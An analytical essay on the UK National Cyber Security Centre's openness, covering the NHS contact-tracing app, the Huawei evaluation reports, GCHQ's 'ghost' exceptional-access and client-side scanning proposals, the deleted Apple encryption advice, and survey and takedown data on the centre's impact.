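The app used Bluetooth to exchange coded identifiers with nearby phones. If a user reported symptoms and agreed to share their data, the app sent a record of their recent contacts to a central NHS server, which worked out whom to warn. Apple and Google were offering a different design, in which the phones did the matching and no central body could see who had been near whom. Levy argued that a central server would help health officials understand how the virus was spreading and spot people who falsely claimed to be ill. Privacy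 researchers, who were probably not reassured by GCHQ's involvement, replied that officials could later use a central record of people's encounters for other purposes.

Two security researchers, Chris Culnane and Vanessa Teague, studied the published code and described seven problems on 19 May. Weaknesses in how the app registered users could let an attacker steal encryption keys and stop people from receiving warnings. The app did not encrypt the contacts it stored on the phone, so police who seized the phone might be able to work out when its owner had met someone. It also changed each phone's identifier only once a day, while the Apple and Google design did so about every 15 minutes. A longer-lasting identifier makes it easier to recognise the same phone in different places and follow its owner.

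The NCSC replied the same day that it already knew about most of these problems and was working on them. Levy accepted several of the criticisms, including the lack of encryption for stored contacts, and said later versions would fix them. He did not accept that the NHS should give up the central server.

Two people with no access to GCHQ found real faults about two weeks after the app's design appeared, and the NCSC's technical director answered them in public. He had good reason to be open, because the app would work only if millions of people trusted it enough to install it. The exchange was much quicker and more specific than the one over three random words. Outsiders can check what the NCSC conceded, but not what it already knew.

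A month later, on 18 June, the government abandoned the central design for the Apple and Google one, which the critics had wanted. It switched because of test results rather than the critics' argument about privacy. The NHS app had detected only 4% of nearby iPhones in the tests, because Apple restricts how apps use Bluetooth in the background.

### The Huawei reports

The most detailed public information about flaws the NCSC has been involved with concerns one company, Huawei. British telecoms operators had bought a lot of Huawei's equipment, and the government worried that China could use it to spy on or disrupt their networks. In 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury to examine the products it sold in Britain. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held British security clearances.

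The government set up the HCSEC Oversight Board in 2014 to check that the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) was competent and independent of Huawei's headquarters. The NCSC's chief executive later chaired the board. Its 2021 report listed a senior Huawei executive as deputy chair, along with members from government and the telecoms industry. Huawei therefore had a seat on the body that published criticism of its products, which makes the criticism harder to dismiss as British propaganda.

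The board published annual reports from 2015, and they became steadily more critical. By 2018 it could offer only "limited assurance" that the government could manage the risks. One reason was that the centre's engineers could not be certain that the code they had examined was the code running in British networks. They read source code, the version of a program that people write, but the equipment runs a machine-readable version that Huawei produced from it. To be sure that the two match, an inspector has to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same result, and Huawei's process was so untidy that the centre often couldn't do this.

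The 2019 report gave examples that any programmer could understand. One product contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. When someone finds a flaw in such a library, the manufacturer has to find and update every copy, and it is easy to miss some. The board also reported that the NCSC believed the defects came from poor engineering rather than Chinese state interference. Criminals and other governments could exploit them just as easily as China could. The disclosure of the NCSC's view on the cause suggests that it was not trying to frighten the public about China.

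The reports left out the details an attacker would need. The evaluation centre told operators the specifics of several hundred flaws and other problems, but the public got only general descriptions. In 2020 the board disclosed that the centre had found a flaw of "national significance" the previous year and that operators had taken extraordinary steps to deal with it, but it did not publish enough detail for anyone to reproduce the attack. Most security researchers would accept this omission while the equipment was in use, although they would normally expect the details once everyone had installed a patch.

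Readers also had nothing to compare the findings with, because the NCSC has not published similar reports on Huawei's main rivals, Ericsson and Nokia. British officials generally believed that Huawei's software was much worse than its rivals', and they may have been right, but the reports could not prove it. Huawei had accepted this scrutiny to keep its place in the British market, and other suppliers had no such reason to do so.

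In July 2020 the government told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The board appears to have published its last report in July 2021, covering its seventh full year of work, although operators could still use some of the equipment for more than six years after that.

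## What happens when GCHQ's interests conflict with public advice?

GCHQ gave up little when the oversight board criticised Huawei's engineering. End-to-end encryption is a harder test. It protects the people the NCSC advises because only their devices hold the keys, so a thief who breaks into the messaging company's servers gets nothing readable. But the company also has nothing readable to hand over when it receives a warrant for a suspect's messages, so GCHQ's intelligence staff lose a source.

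In 2018 and 2022, senior officials from both sides of the agency signed detailed papers about this problem and took a good deal of criticism for them. In 2025 the NCSC deleted advice that recommended encryption, without announcing or explaining the change.

### The silent participant

In November 2018 the American website Lawfare published *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate*, by Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, and Crispin Robinson, GCHQ's technical director for cryptanalysis, or code-breaking. Levy and Robinson (2018) complained that governments and companies argued loudly about encryption without discussing any details. They suggested one specific approach, in which a messaging company could "silently add a law enforcement participant" to a chat or call.

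Critics soon called this the ghost proposal. Suppose investigators have a warrant for the messages of a suspect, Dan, who is chatting with his friend Eve. The method would work roughly like this:

1. Dan's phone asks the messaging company for Eve's public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only Eve's phone can decrypt.
2. The company sends Eve's key, and with it a key that belongs to the investigators.
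3. Dan's phone encrypts his messages for both keys, as it would in a group chat with three members.
4. The app would normally tell Dan and Eve that someone had joined, but the company has changed the software to hide this notice.
5. The investigators decrypt the messages with their own private key.

The method doesn't require anyone to break the encryption. Levy and Robinson compared it to the crocodile clips that engineers once attached to telephone lines, and thought it no more intrusive. They explained that "law enforcement" was their shorthand for every agency with legal authority to get such data, including intelligence agencies, so the silent participant could be GCHQ.

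They thought the main alternative, having investigators hack a suspect's phone, was worse. It works only if the government keeps a stock of unfixed flaws, while industry and privacy groups want the government to disclose the flaws it finds.

The essay also set out six principles:

- Governments should seek access only for a legitimate need, with legal authorisation, and when it is the least intrusive way to proceed.
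- Investigators have to adapt as technology changes.
- They cannot expect to get everything every time.
- Access must be targeted, and must not give governments free run of users' data.
- It must not fundamentally change the trust between a company and its users.
- Transparency is essential.

Levy and Robinson ruled out a government-controlled global key that could unlock anyone's data, calling the idea "catastrophically dumb". In CESG's design for phone calls, the network provider had held such a key.

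The two men described the silent participant only as a way to start a discussion, but they gave the principles more weight. They had written the principles with colleagues from across government, and said these would "constrain any exceptional access solution". Exceptional access is the usual term for a government's targeted, authorised access to a user's data with the company's help.

### The open letter

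The reply, *Open Letter to GCHQ* (2019), came six months later. Its 47 signatories included technology companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp, campaign groups such as Human Rights Watch and Privacy International, and security experts such as Bruce Schneier and Philip Zimmermann. Franklin and Thompson (2019) presented the letter in *Open Letter to GCHQ on the Threats Posed by the Ghost Proposal* on Lawfare, which had also published the proposal. The signatories welcomed the invitation to talk and supported all six principles, but asked GCHQ to abandon the ghost proposal.

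Their main objection concerned authentication, which is how users know who is at the other end. Two Signal or WhatsApp users can compare a long number that the app derives from both their keys. The number changes if either key changes, which may mean that someone is listening. To keep the extra participant secret, the company would have to alter how the encryption works or make the app mislead its users. Levy and Robinson were right that the cipher could stay the same, but encryption does little for users who can't find out who holds the keys.

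The signatories also pointed out that the company couldn't change the software for Dan alone. Everyone's app would need the ability to hide a participant, so a bug in that feature could expose every user. Abusers might work for an organisation with access to the feature, or know how to hack into it. Repressive governments could demand the same service. The signatories also questioned the promise of transparency, because British law lets the government forbid a company to admit that it has received such a demand.

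Levy and Robinson gave a partial answer in their essay, which was that users already trust the company to write decent code and protect its systems. The signatories accepted that the overwhelming majority also rely on the provider to connect them to the right people. But the ghost proposal would still have removed a safeguard, because the few who do check numbers probably help protect everyone else. A company that added strangers to many conversations would risk being caught by one of them.

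Levy's public reply was brief. Meyer (2019), in *British Spies Tried to End Tech’s Encryption Debate*, quoted him welcoming the response and saying that the "hypothetical proposal was always intended as a starting point for discussion". In that statement, he didn't address any of the technical objections.

### Scanning on people's phones

In July 2022 the same two officials published a much longer paper on a different problem. Many companies look for child sexual abuse by comparing the images that pass through their servers with a database of known abuse images. End-to-end encryption prevents this because the servers cannot read the images. One possible remedy, client-side scanning, runs the check on the user's phone, where the image is still readable.

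Apple had introduced a system like this in 2021, and security researchers quickly found weaknesses in it. In *Bugs in our Pockets*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) warned that such scanning could fail, that people could evade or abuse it, and that governments would come under enormous pressure to extend it beyond abuse images.

*Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (Levy and Robinson, 2022) begins by separating the problem into seven kinds of behaviour, because a measure that works against one may be useless against another. For example, two teenagers who willingly exchange nude pictures need very different treatment from an adult who is grooming a child.

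Levy and Robinson were also frank about the figures. In 2021, the American body that collects companies' reports of suspected abuse received 29.4 million, a number people often cite to show the scale of the problem. Levy and Robinson wrote that it meant little without context. Britain's National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports from that body and referred 20,038 of them to local police. More than 6,500 people were arrested or attended a police interview voluntarily that year over offences related to child abuse, but Levy and Robinson admitted that they couldn't show how many convictions the companies' reports had led to.

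Levy and Robinson then answered three objections to scanning on phones. They give the same answers in a shorter version for Lawfare, *Is It Possible to Reconcile Encryption and Child Safety?* (2022).

People can make harmless images that the software wrongly flags as abuse, and might send them to someone they want to get into trouble. Levy and Robinson replied that several people check a report before it reaches the police.

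Users cannot tell which images the software is looking for, so a government might add other kinds of image to its list. The authors proposed that child protection charities agree on one list, with cryptographic proof that it contains nothing else. This would make secret additions difficult, but a parliament could still openly change what the list is for. The authors conceded that the legal and policy problems were probably harder than the technical ones.

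Finally, offenders could disable the scanner on their own phones. Levy and Robinson accepted that this was a problem when offenders send images to each other, but thought it mattered much less in grooming cases, because the child's phone could run the check and the child would have no reason to tamper with it. They concluded that they had "found no reason" why companies could not use scanning safely in many situations.

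Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge and Edinburgh who co-wrote the 2021 warning, replied to the paper that October in *Chat Control or Child Protection?* (Anderson, 2022). He welcomed the paper for widening the debate but disputed most of it. He described its authors as the British government's "head gamekeeper and head poacher".

Anderson's most damaging point was about the number of false alarms. Levy and Robinson had suggested that software on the phone could look for the language of grooming, and draft laws in Britain and the European Union took a similar approach. Anderson wrote that software which judges messages by their text alone often gets 5–10% of them wrong. People in the EU send and receive about 10 billion messages a day, so wrongly flagging 10% of them would raise a billion false alarms daily, or 625 for each of Europe's 1.6 million police officers. Even an error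 rate of 0.001%, far lower than he thought achievable, would produce 100,000 a day. The National Crime Agency needed 200 staff to sort through about that many reports in a year.

These numbers are a stronger objection to the draft laws than to Levy and Robinson's proposal. Under their proposal, the phone would warn the child and suggest reporting the conversation, but the child would decide whether to report it. Anderson accepted that an alarm under the user's control might well be lawful. But he doubted that a child who used it would reach anyone, because companies try to avoid paying people to deal with complaints.

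He also criticised the paper's starting point, arguing that its categories suited investigators, while most violence against children happens within families and calls for social workers, teachers and local police. He estimated that the National Crime Agency's reports led to about 750 prosecutions a year, under 3% of all prosecutions for indecent images. The estimate is rough because official data could not link reports to prosecutions, but the officials who wanted more scanning had no better one.

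### Did the papers achieve anything?

They changed few minds. In 2022, three years after the open letter, Levy and Robinson still described exceptional access as a simple idea. Alec Muffett, a security expert, wrote in *All Watched Over By Filters Of Loving Grace* that he was not "terribly surprised" by their new paper. He tagged his post with the name of the ghost proposal, so the earlier essay had probably used up some of the goodwill its authors needed.

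But the papers improved the debate. Governments had often asked for access to encrypted messages without saying how it might work, so critics had to guess what they were arguing against. Susan Landau, a security researcher who opposed the proposal, wrote in Lawfare that the 2018 essay was "something different" from the usual arguments. She could then object specifically that changing how phones agree on their keys would make the system more complex and mistakes more likely. Anderson could be similarly specific about error rates.

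Both sides of the exchange also pointed readers to evidence. Levy and Robinson admitted that they had no framework for weighing the benefits and harms of scanning, and referred readers to REPHRAIN, a university research centre that was preparing one. The centre evaluated five prototypes that GCHQ and the Home Office had paid for. Anderson wrote in *Bugs still considered harmful* that REPHRAIN's report might be worth reading.

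The principles may have been the most useful part. By publishing them, GCHQ's officials gave outsiders a standard for judging the government's later conduct. The signatories of the open letter immediately argued that a hidden participant would break the officials' own principles on trust and transparency. People could apply the same standard when the government later gave Apple a secret order.

### The advice that disappeared

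On 11 October 2024 the NCSC published a web page and a seven-page booklet called *Cyber security tips for barristers, solicitors, and legal professionals*. According to Computer Weekly's *UK cyber security damaged by ‘clumsy Home Office political censorship’*, the guidance listed 37 steps, one of which told lawyers with Apple devices to turn on Advanced Data Protection (ADP).

Advanced Data Protection (ADP) is an optional setting for iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Apple normally holds the keys to a customer's iCloud backups, photos and notes, so it can decrypt them if it receives a lawful request. If the customer turns on ADP, only the customer's devices hold those keys. This is useful to lawyers because they hold confidential information about their clients. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, says lawyers have faced repeated hacking attempts.

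In their 2018 essay, Levy and Robinson mentioned cloud backups as a possible source of data when investigators could not get into a suspect's phone. ADP closes off that source. The NCSC still recommended it to lawyers, which is some evidence that its specialists could publish good advice even when it made GCHQ's other work harder. But GCHQ's intelligence staff may not have minded much whether lawyers used it.

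Four months later, the *Washington Post* reported that the Home Office had given Apple a technical capability notice. Keenan and Basri (2026) explain in *The Ticker Tape* that such a notice makes a company develop and keep the ability to help when a warrant arrives, which can include the ability to remove encryption the company has applied. The notice does not itself authorise surveillance, and the company must not reveal it without the Home Secretary's permission. The Home Office, not GCHQ, issues these notices, but intelligence agencies can benefit from the access they preserve.

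Apple then announced that it could no longer offer ADP to new users in the UK. It said it was "deeply disappointed" and that it had never built a backdoor and never would. It gave no reason, and The Record noted that if the cause was a notice, the law would have prevented Apple from saying so.

| Date | Event | How the public knows |
|---|---|---|
| 11 October 2024 | The NCSC advises lawyers to use ADP | Archived copies of the advice |
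| 7 February 2025 | News breaks of an order to Apple | *Washington Post* report |
| February 2025 | Apple withdraws ADP from new UK users | Apple's statement |
| 24 February 2025 | The NCSC removes its advice | Computer Weekly's report |
| 19 August 2025 | The UK agrees to drop its demand for access to Americans' data | Statement by Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence |
| September 2025 | The Home Office issues a new order | *Financial Times* report |
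| 19 November 2026 | A tribunal confirms that Apple has received a notice | Published judgment |

When the order first made the news, Muffett told the MP David Davis that the government itself recommended ADP to people at risk, and he kept a screenshot. Weeks later, another observer, Pat Walshe, found that the page had changed and the advice was gone.

The NCSC had removed its page for lawyers and redirected readers to weaker advice that already existed. The change at first looked like a rewrite, but Muffett, in *NCSC, GCHQ, UK Gov’t expunge advice to “use Apple encryption”*, noticed that the web address had changed too and traced the redirect. The old address now led to a page for "high-risk individuals" in a collection called "Defending Democracy". Another security expert, Runa Sandvik, had complained in April 2024 that this page failed to mention end-to-end encryption for iCloud. It recommended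 Lockdown Mode, a different Apple feature that does not encrypt iCloud data.

Anyone could repeat Muffett's check, and the National Archives had saved copies of the missing advice. The Bar Council confirmed that the NCSC had not told it about the removal. These facts are well documented, but they don't show who ordered the removal or why.

Muffett asked whether the government was trying to cover up its earlier support for ADP. Ian Brown, a cyber security expert, was more confident and told Computer Weekly that the page's removal "looks like clumsy Home Office political censorship". The timing supports his claim, and the Home Office had a motive, since another part of government recommending the feature would have been awkward for it. But Brown offered no document or witness, and the NCSC's managers could have removed the page on their own initiative to avoid embarrassment.

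In March 2025, Computer Weekly asked the NCSC who had ordered the removal and why. The NCSC declined to answer and referred the questions to the Home Office, which didn't answer either. The referral is weak evidence for Brown's theory. The NCSC could have explained a routine change to its own website, but press officers often pass questions about a sensitive dispute to the department in charge of it.

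One innocent reason to change the advice is that lawyers who had not already turned on ADP could no longer do so. That would justify removing one step out of 37, but Computer Weekly found the others still valid, and the replacement page did not mention encryption at all. Lawyers who had already turned on ADP, perhaps because the NCSC told them to, also needed to know whether to keep it. The NCSC could have written that Apple had withdrawn the feature in Britain and suggested other precautions. Apple had already announced the withdrawal, so this would not have confirmed any secret order.

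### What the tribunal confirmed

For almost two years the government refused to say whether the order existed. Apple challenged it in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, and the Home Office wanted to keep even the case's existence secret. The tribunal rejected that level of secrecy in April 2025 (Singh and Johnson, 2025, *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*). Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals brought their own claim. The tribunal later dismissed Apple's first case, citing a change of circumstances, and Apple began a second in July 2026.

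Someone asked the Home Office about the notice under the Freedom of Information Act, and it refused to confirm or deny that it held any information. In February, the regulator accepted the refusal under section 23 in ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026).

Nine months later, in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026), the Investigatory Powers Tribunal reached a different result because it had to consider harm, which is irrelevant under section 23. It found that the government had not shown that confirming the notice would damage national security.

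The press reports were important to that finding. *The Times* had written that "Home Office sources" confirmed the notice, and the three judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), also listed articles in which the *Financial Times* quoted senior British officials. The Home Secretary gave evidence that officials had consistently neither confirmed nor denied the notice, and that an investigation had identified no government source. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) notes that the Home Secretary gave no details of the investigation. The tribunal inferred that the government had authorised the briefings, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). If that inference was right, officials were giving newspapers information that ministers told the court was too dangerous to release.

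GCHQ's own specialists, Levy and Robinson, had undermined the case for secrecy in their 2018 essay, where they predicted that the details of any access scheme might well become public. They did not expect criminals to simply move to other services once they knew about it. The journalist Alexander Martin (2026) recalled the essay in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*. It let him compare the government's position with what its own experts had said when no order was at stake, though it did not decide the case.

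The victory for openness was limited. The judges agreed that publishing the content of the notice would damage national security, and they did not decide whether the notice was lawful. They expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027, part of it in secret. The account that the government issued an earlier order, then withdrew and replaced it, still rests on press reports and American statements. In late November 2026, new users in Britain still could not turn on ADP. Apple had told existing users that they would eventually have to switch it off to keep their iCloud accounts, but had not set a deadline.

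### Who should strike the balance?

After the ruling, a government spokesperson defended the order to Apple. The spokesperson said judges can authorise the police to search a criminal's home, car or post, and "the online world is no different". The spokesperson accepted that privacy matters a great deal, but said it should not make the public less safe, and that elected governments and independent judges should decide such matters, not technology companies. According to the spokesperson, the order "simply requires" Apple to maintain an ability it had used to help the authorities for years.

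Much of this is reasonable. A government has to protect people from hackers and also catch murderers, and it would be strange if Apple's engineers could decide how to balance the two for the whole country by changing a setting. But the comparison with a search warrant is imperfect, because a warrant for one house doesn't weaken the neighbours' locks. The notice appears to have led Apple to withdraw stronger encryption from everyone in Britain who had not yet turned it on, even though investigators would still need a warrant to read any particular person's files.

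The 2018 principles also offer the government some support. Levy and Robinson wrote that companies should not knowingly remove access that helps to protect the public "where there's no real customer benefit". But the NCSC's missing booklet was good evidence that ADP did benefit lawyers.

The need for balance also doesn't explain the NCSC's silence. Ministers can decide that investigators' access matters more than a particular security feature, and the NCSC can then tell people what protection they have left. When it removes the advice without explanation, readers can no longer tell whether a gap in its guidance reflects the experts' judgement or somebody else's interests. A lawyer who reads the replacement page might conclude that the NCSC sees no need to encrypt backups.

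Levy and Robinson's papers were unpopular, but readers knew who was making the argument, which parts of GCHQ the authors worked for and what they wanted. In 2025, by contrast, the NCSC gave no explanation, so its critics assumed the worst. If the true reason was harmless, the NCSC damaged its reputation unnecessarily.

The comparison is a little unfair to the people who ran the NCSC in 2025, because they had to deal with an order whose existence the government refused to admit. Levy and Robinson were writing about hypothetical systems, so they could be open with little risk to any operation. Levy might have stayed silent in their successors' position too. But if GCHQ's staff can speak freely about encryption only until the government acts on it, the public loses their openness when it would be most useful.

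When the NCSC opened, Brown and other experts warned against putting it inside GCHQ. In the United States, the civilian cyber security agency CISA is separate from the National Security Agency, and it has told people at high risk to use end-to-end encryption consistently. But if Brown is right about the missing page, the pressure came from the Home Office, which is not part of GCHQ. An NCSC inside another department would still have answered to the same government, and to resist it would have needed a legal right to publish security advice without a minister's approval.

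## What evidence is there that the openness works?

When the NCSC deleted its advice to lawyers, the damage depended on how many lawyers had read the page, how many had turned on Apple's encryption because of it, whether that made them safer, and whether the deletion made them trust the centre less. These are separate questions, because a firm can read advice and ignore it, or follow it and still be hacked. A firm that has never heard of the NCSC can be safer because its IT supplier follows the centre's guidance. People can also trust the centre without having read anything it has published. The evidence gets thinner in roughly the order listed above, from reach to trust.

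### How many people see the advice?

The best figures on reach come from a yearly survey that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissions with the Home Office. For the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the research company Ipsos questioned a random sample of 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025, mostly by telephone, and held 44 longer interviews. The survey leaves out sole traders and most of the public sector. According to DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report*, firms with fewer than ten employees make up 81% of the weighted business sample, so an average for all businesses mostly describes very small ones.

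Interviewers asked half the sample where, if anywhere, their organisation had sought information, advice or guidance on cyber threats in the past year. In telephone interviews, they did not suggest any answers. About 1% of businesses named the NCSC, much as in earlier years, while 27% named an outside consultant or IT provider. More than half had not sought outside advice.

That 1% understates the centre's reach. People forget the names of websites, and a consultant may pass on NCSC guidance without saying where it came from. Interviewers therefore read the other half of the sample a list of government campaigns, guides and codes, and asked, "Which, if any, of the following have you heard of?" 58% of businesses recognised at least one, up from 38% a year earlier.

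This result may overstate the success, because the new list included two extra codes of practice, which gave people more chances to say yes. One of them, the Software Security Code of Practice, is a voluntary code for companies that develop or sell software. The government launched it in May 2025, only months before the survey. Even so, 21% of the smallest businesses said they had heard of it, compared with 15% for *10 Steps to Cyber Security*, which dates from 2012. Some of them probably said yes only because the name sounded plausible.

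| Share of businesses that had heard of it | Under 10 staff | 10–49 | 50–249 | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Aware (campaign for individuals and small firms) | 29% | 30% | 44% | 60% |
| *10 Steps to Cyber Security* | 15% | 23% | 34% | 49% |
| Cyber Essentials (certificate for basic protections) | 14% | 25% | 56% | 64% |
| Software Security Code of Practice | 21% | 23% | 29% | 51% |

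Part of the rise is real, because recognition of the first three schemes in the table went up among businesses after several years of decline, and a longer list doesn't obviously explain that. But recognition of those schemes has changed little over ten years. Recognition of the NCSC's guides for small businesses didn't rise significantly either. It was 13% among firms with fewer than 50 staff, the same as the year before.

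In the longer interviews, some small firms said government guidance seemed meant for bigger organisations with more complicated systems. One owner wanted "a really simple" guide to what a small business should think about. The NCSC already publishes a Small Business Guide that sets out basic steps. The owner may have found it too difficult, but given the 13% figure, they more likely had never seen it.

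### How many act on it?

Interviewers then asked everyone who recognised something on the list what their organisation had "changed or implemented" in response to government guidance. Of the businesses asked, 38% described at least one change, such as training staff or updating a firewall. That is about 22% of all businesses, a respectable result for voluntary advice.

The share who had done nothing rose from 39% to 46% among businesses and from 35% to 51% among charities. The longer list may partly explain this too, because someone who only half recognises a scheme's name is unlikely to have acted on it.

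These answers do not show that the guidance caused the changes. Many of the organisations that Ipsos interviewed at length said that news of large attacks, including some on retailers, had made their managers take cyber security more seriously. Suppose a wholesaler's chief executive reads about such an attack, finds the NCSC's website and hires a security company. The wholesaler could truthfully tell Ipsos that it had made a change after seeing government guidance, but it might have hired the company without the guidance.

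Only 17% of businesses had heard of the *10 Steps* guide, but 94% had done something that DSIT counts towards at least one of its steps. The 94% is almost no evidence of the guide's influence, because any kind of backup is enough for one step and firms backed up their files long before the NCSC existed.

The survey is no better as a measure of whether businesses are safer. The share of businesses reporting a breach or attack in the previous year fell from 50% in the 2023/24 survey to 43% in each of the next two, but firms can report only what they notice. Large businesses have more defences than the smallest ones, yet 69% of them report a breach or attack, against 42% of the smallest, presumably because they attract more attacks and have staff who look for them.

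### What the first Active Cyber Defence report measured

Levy's Active Cyber Defence services offer better evidence about security. The centre's leaders promised performance data in 2016, and Levy published a report on the services' first year in February 2018, according to Think Digital Partners (2018).

The programme had four main services:

- Web Check looked for common weaknesses in public bodies' websites.
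- An email standard called DMARC helped email companies reject messages that falsely claimed to come from a government address.
- A filter stopped public bodies' computers from connecting to sites known to be malicious. At its busiest, in December 2017, it answered 1.23 billion requests a week.
- The takedown service dealt with phishing sites, which imitate a bank or government department to steal people's passwords and money.

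The best-known numbers come from the takedown service. A contractor, Netcraft, searches the internet for fake sites and notifies each site's owner or hosting company so they can remove it. NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence The Third Year* notes that departments benefit without signing up.

In its first year the service removed 121,479 phishing sites hosted in the UK, whoever they imitated, and 18,067 sites worldwide that imitated British government bodies. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC’s ‘Active Cyber Defence’ Initiative Boasts Impressive First-Year Results* reported that the UK's share of the world's visible phishing fell from 5.3% in June 2016 to 3.1% in November 2017. The average time a fake government site stayed up fell from 42 hours to 10, according to Holyrood's *National Cyber Security Centre programme prevents millions of cyber attacks*.

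The fall in the UK's share got the most attention, but it is the weaker of the two results. The share depends on how much phishing is hosted elsewhere. If Britain hosts 53 of the world's 1,000 phishing sites, its share is 5.3%. If the world total grows to about 1,710 and Britain still hosts 53, its share falls to 3.1% even though no sites have been removed. The share also counts sites by where they are hosted, so a criminal who moves a fake British bank site from a server in London to one abroad improves the UK's figure but protects none of the bank's customers.

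The removal times are more convincing because they measure what the service was designed to do, and a site that disappears sooner has less time to deceive people. But the "average" of 10 hours is probably a median, meaning that half the sites had gone within 10 hours. Holyrood reported that the service removed 65% of the fake government sites within 24 hours, so the other 35% lasted longer than a day and would alone contribute at least 8.4 hours to a mean. For the mean to be 10 hours, the rest would have had to vanish within about two and a half hours on average, and none of the slow ones could have lasted much beyond a day. A median is a sensible choice, but it doesn't show the sites that stayed up for weeks.

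### Did the criminals move on?

Readers can look for side effects in the NCSC's next report. Criminals imitated HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, more than any other government body. Intelligent CIO Europe reported that fake HMRC sites fell from 16,064 in 2017 to 6,752 in 2018, a drop of 58%. The number of separate campaigns, each of which can involve several sites, fell by 46%.

But the total number of fake government sites that the service removed fell much less, from 18,067 to 14,124. If both years' totals cover the same kinds of site, those imitating bodies other than HMRC rose from about 2,000 to about 7,400. Criminals may have switched to easier brands when HMRC became harder to imitate, or Netcraft may have become better at finding the other sites. Professional Security reported that phishing against universities also increased sharply, and that the NCSC admitted it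 did not know how the criminals planned to make money from the stolen passwords.

The NCSC's leaders had expected something like this. When the first report came out, one of its directors warned that criminals would change their tactics in response, according to ITPro's *NCSC blocks millions of cyber attacks launched against UK*. The government's whole strategy relied on a kind of displacement. Hannigan explains that ministers wanted Britain to be so well defended that criminals would look for easier targets abroad. He calls the economic benefit a "long-term bet" that would stay untested for some time, because meaningful data on cyber security are hard to collect.

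The number of removals is also inconclusive. The service took down about 142,000 phishing sites in the UK in 2018, about 17% more than in the first year, while Professional Security's *NCSC review* put the UK's share of global phishing at 2.4%. The increase could mean a better service, more crime or both.

Levy later admitted that many cyber security metrics count inputs, and that selection biases some of the data. The 1.23 billion weekly requests, for example, measure how much public bodies used the filter but not how many infections it prevented. Selection affects any service that organisations choose to join, because those that join probably care more about security already. It also affects the takedown data, which include only the fake sites that somebody found.

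Outsiders can work all this out because the NCSC published the numbers, which is a real success for openness. But the services would work about as well in secret, since a fake tax site can be taken offline without telling the public how many others were. Active Cyber Defence is therefore good evidence that GCHQ's specialists can reduce common attacks, but it does little to show that talking about their work makes anyone safer.

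The NCSC kept publishing these reports for at least five years. In the fifth, *Active Cyber Defence*, which covers 2021, the NCSC asks readers to suggest better data and "comparisons or pointers to similar efforts". A comparison with another country would have been the most useful addition, because it could show whether phishing sites were disappearing faster everywhere. It is unclear whether the series continues, although the NCSC still offers Active Cyber Defence services and publishes a general review every year.

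### Why are more incidents hard to interpret?

The NCSC's most quoted numbers come from its annual reviews. In the year to August 2025, the centre received 1,727 tips about possible incidents and decided that 429 needed its support, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025). It rated 204 of them nationally significant, up from 89 the year before. It put 18 in the second-highest of its six categories, almost 50% more than a year earlier, according to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*.

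The total of 429 incidents had barely changed, however. Briefly's *NCSC demands action amid 50% surge in major UK cyberattacks* puts it at one fewer than the year before. Briefly is a news aggregator and not a strong source. It also reports, in the same passage, that nationally significant attacks rose by 48%, but they more than doubled. The 48% is probably their share of all incidents, since the 204 such attacks were 48% of the 429 incidents. If Briefly is right about the total, that share was about 21% a year earlier.

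So the NCSC was handling the same number of incidents but considered far more of them serious. The main explanation is probably that attacks became more damaging. But staff also choose which tips to take up and how to rate them. If the team can handle only about 430 cases a year, it might respond to a worsening threat by turning away smaller cases, and the total would stay flat however many attacks there were.

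Reports could rise even as attacks fall, if victims come to trust the NCSC more. If Britain suffered 1,000 serious attacks in a year and victims reported 20% of them, the NCSC would hear about 200. If there were only 800 attacks the next year but victims reported 30%, it would hear about 240, a 20% rise in reports despite a 20% fall in attacks. Reports could also fall while attacks rose, if victims lost confidence and reported less. Nobody can tell whether a change in reports reflects a change in attacks without a separate estimate of how many go unreported, and many do. In the Breaches Survey, only 40% of businesses that had noticed a breach or attack told anyone outside the organisation about their most disruptive one.

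The 2026 review covers the year to August 2026. NCSC's *7 things we learned* (2026) draws lessons from 337 incidents. That is well below the earlier figure of 429, but the centre may not have drawn on every incident of the year, so the figures don't establish that incidents fell.

Much of what the NCSC announced with the review is closer to an input than a result. Martin, the journalist at The Record, reported £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses across the economy and £60 million for the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents. A pilot project that tested government systems found "hundreds of potential security issues". This finding is more informative than the funding figures, but a reader would also want to know how many of the issues were real and how many the departments had fixed.

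The RUSI researcher Joseph Jarnecki wrote that the 2025 figures pointed to a wider uncertainty about whether Britain's strategy was "moving the dial fast enough" (*Joseph Jarnecki responds to the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review*, 2025). In 2019 the National Audit Office, which examines public spending, credited the government with setting up the NCSC but found that the government did not know whether its wider cyber strategy would meet its goals. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee agreed that the strategy lacked a strong evidence base. Both were judging the national programme and its value for money, so their findings provide little evidence about the NCSC's openness.

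### Do people trust the NCSC?

People can trust an organisation in some respects but not others. A company might trust the NCSC to understand ransomware and to keep a secret, but not to give impartial advice about encryption that GCHQ would like to get around. Someone who trusts GCHQ to catch terrorists may have no view about its advice on backups.

Polls after Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 generally found more Britons content with the intelligence agencies' powers than worried by them, which fits Hannigan's statement that public opinion "had always been supportive of GCHQ". But those polls were about surveillance and were taken before the NCSC existed. They cannot show whether people believe security advice from the same agency, or whether the NCSC's openness changed anyone's mind. The size of GCHQ's social media following is even weaker evidence, since people may follow an intelligence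 agency because they like its puzzles, want a job there or dislike it.

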